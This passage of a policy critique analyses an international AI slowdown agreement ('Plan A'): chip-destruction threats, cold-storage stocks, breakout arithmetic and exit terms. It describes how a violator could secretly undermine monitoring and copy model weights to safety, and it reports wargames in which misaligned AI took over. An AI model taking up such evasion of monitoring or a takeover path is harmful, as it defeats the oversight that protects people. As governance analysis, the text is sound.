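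The cold-storage shares give China a further reason to hesitate. Plan A would cut the American advantage in compute to less than two to one by 2040, and the destruction would return it to ten to one. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of how compute speeds up progress, American research would go from about 1.5 times as fast as Chinese research to five times as fast, if both countries had equally good methods. China would have slowed the United States enormously, but itself even more. More equal shares would make China's threat more credible, but the United States would then leave the agreement with a smaller advantage than it had on entering, and might refuse to sign.

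Kokotajlo accepts that destruction would cause huge losses and sees this as an advantage, because governments would use it only to stop something they feared even more. They would settle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. If the losses were small, governments would threaten destruction over tariffs.

Kokotajlo also agrees that the threat could fail. In one example, a new American president favours AI, researchers have made real progress on safety, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but are not frightened enough to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo considers this better than the present course, because the world would have had several years to prepare and the remaining risk would seem fairly low. This is a fair defence of the plan as a whole, but it relies on governments judging the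 risk correctly, and Kokotajlo names bad judgement by regulators as the team's main concern.

Davidson suggests that as the overhang grows, governments could authorise highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would be catastrophic, and the lack of a clear signal makes false alarms likely.

A government might also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critique's author imagines China doing so because its economy depends less on AI chips than America's, or an unstable American president doing so on impulse. He or she would like governments to have to try a dispute procedure first, such as the World Trade Organization's. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and would gladly adopt a better governance system if somebody proposed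 one. The lack of a dispute procedure is a serious gap because governments will want to know how to settle a dispute before they give each other power over much of their economies.

### What remains after the chips are gone

Even if chips were destroyed promptly and completely, model weights and methods would survive. Davidson describes how a careful violator would exploit this. It would first undermine the monitoring and secretly start its intelligence explosion, continually copying the latest weights and discoveries to a safe place. It would also prepare to defend its own data centres for as long as possible and to destroy its rival's as soon as the rival noticed. When both sides fell back on the chips in cold storage, the violator would have much better models to run on its share.

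Slowing outgoing network connections would make model weights a little harder to leak, but someone could still carry them out on a portable drive. New methods are harder to contain, since an engineer can remember the main idea or write it on a page. Nobody has proposed a reliable way to reverse either kind of leak.

Cold storage restores the earlier balance of chips but not of power, even if nobody steals anything. Under Plan A, China would have caught up with the United States in published methods, and probably in chip technology too, and would keep that knowledge after a collapse. One of the plan's authors suggests adding safer items to the protected stocks over time, such as models built with inefficient but safe methods, and chips that can run only those models. A country falling back on its stock would then at least have something useful to run that did not move it towards the forbidden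 capability.

Governments could avoid the need for a threat by dismantling the chip supply chain and dispersing its engineers at the start. No leader would then have to choose destruction in the middle of a crisis. A commenter on *AI 2040* expects that, if such an agreement failed, rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement. The team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, except that it would give a covert project a bigger advantage. Kokotajlo would also be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres, since a party that broke the deal would need time to build them.

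### How likely a breakdown is

One member of the AI Futures Project estimates about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously decay within ten years. Another estimates around a 20 per cent chance that a covert project would overtake those keeping to the deal, or come close enough to force them to abandon it. The second forecaster expects a breakdown to have slightly better consequences than a successful covert project, but considers breakdown the bigger risk because it is much more likely.

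These are personal judgements about a kind of agreement that has never existed, but they come from people who favour a deal, have worked on one in detail, and put the chance of collapse within ten years at 50 per cent. If the risk were the same every year, that would mean about 7 per cent a year, and 29 per cent over Finke's five-year term. The actual risk would probably rise and fall with elections, and grow as the chips accumulated.

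The project has also run about ten exercises that begin with the United States and China interested in a deal like Plan A. In roughly two, according to Kokotajlo, the players restricted compute for several years without being able to see what companies used it for. They made little progress on safety, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Ten games are too few to estimate a probability, but these two illustrate how an agreement can fail without anyone cheating.

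### Exit terms to look for

Someone reviewing a draft agreement should be able to find an answer to each of these in the text:

| Exit term | What the text should settle |
|---|---|
| Grounds for leaving | Which events justify withdrawal, and who decides if other parties dispute them |
| Notice | A period long enough for the slowest remaining party to restore what it gave up, and shorter than outsiders need to add comparable compute |
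| Conduct during the notice | Whether inspections and limits continue to the last day, and when the other parties may start restoring |
| Expiry | Whether the limits continue or lapse if the parties cannot agree on renewal |
| Protected stocks | How many chips each party keeps, where it keeps them, and how the others check |
| Surplus chips and factories | Who disables them, how, and within how many hours or days |
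| Trigger | What evidence is enough, who decides, and which lesser penalties come first |
| Models and methods | Which versions each party may keep, and how fast data may leave the sites that hold the rest |

The reviewer can then test the answers by assuming that the agreement ends on a particular day. Suppose the protected stocks total 20 million H100-equivalents, in the proportions Davidson reports, and the forbidden project takes 60 million chip-months. The United States, with 16 million chips, would finish in just under four months, and China, with 1.6 million, in just over three years. Reinstalling chips from storage could add up to five months to each estimate.

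If methods became ten times as efficient while the agreement was in force, the American stock would do the work in 11 days and the other stock in just under four months. Reinstalling the chips, which takes five months, would then account for almost all of the American breakout time. The agreement should therefore reduce the protected stocks as methods improve, and keep the chips out of their racks, in buildings without the power to run them.
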